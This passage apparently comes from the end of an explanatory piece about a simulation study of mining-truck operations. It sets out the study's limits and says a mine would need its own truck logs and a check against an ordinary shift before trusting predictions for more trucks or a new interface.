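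The study didn't cover misunderstood language, because the operators didn't give orders in words. A mine that wanted to use the method would need logs from its own trucks. It would also have to check that the simulation reproduced an ordinary shift before relying on its prediction for a different number of trucks or a new interface.
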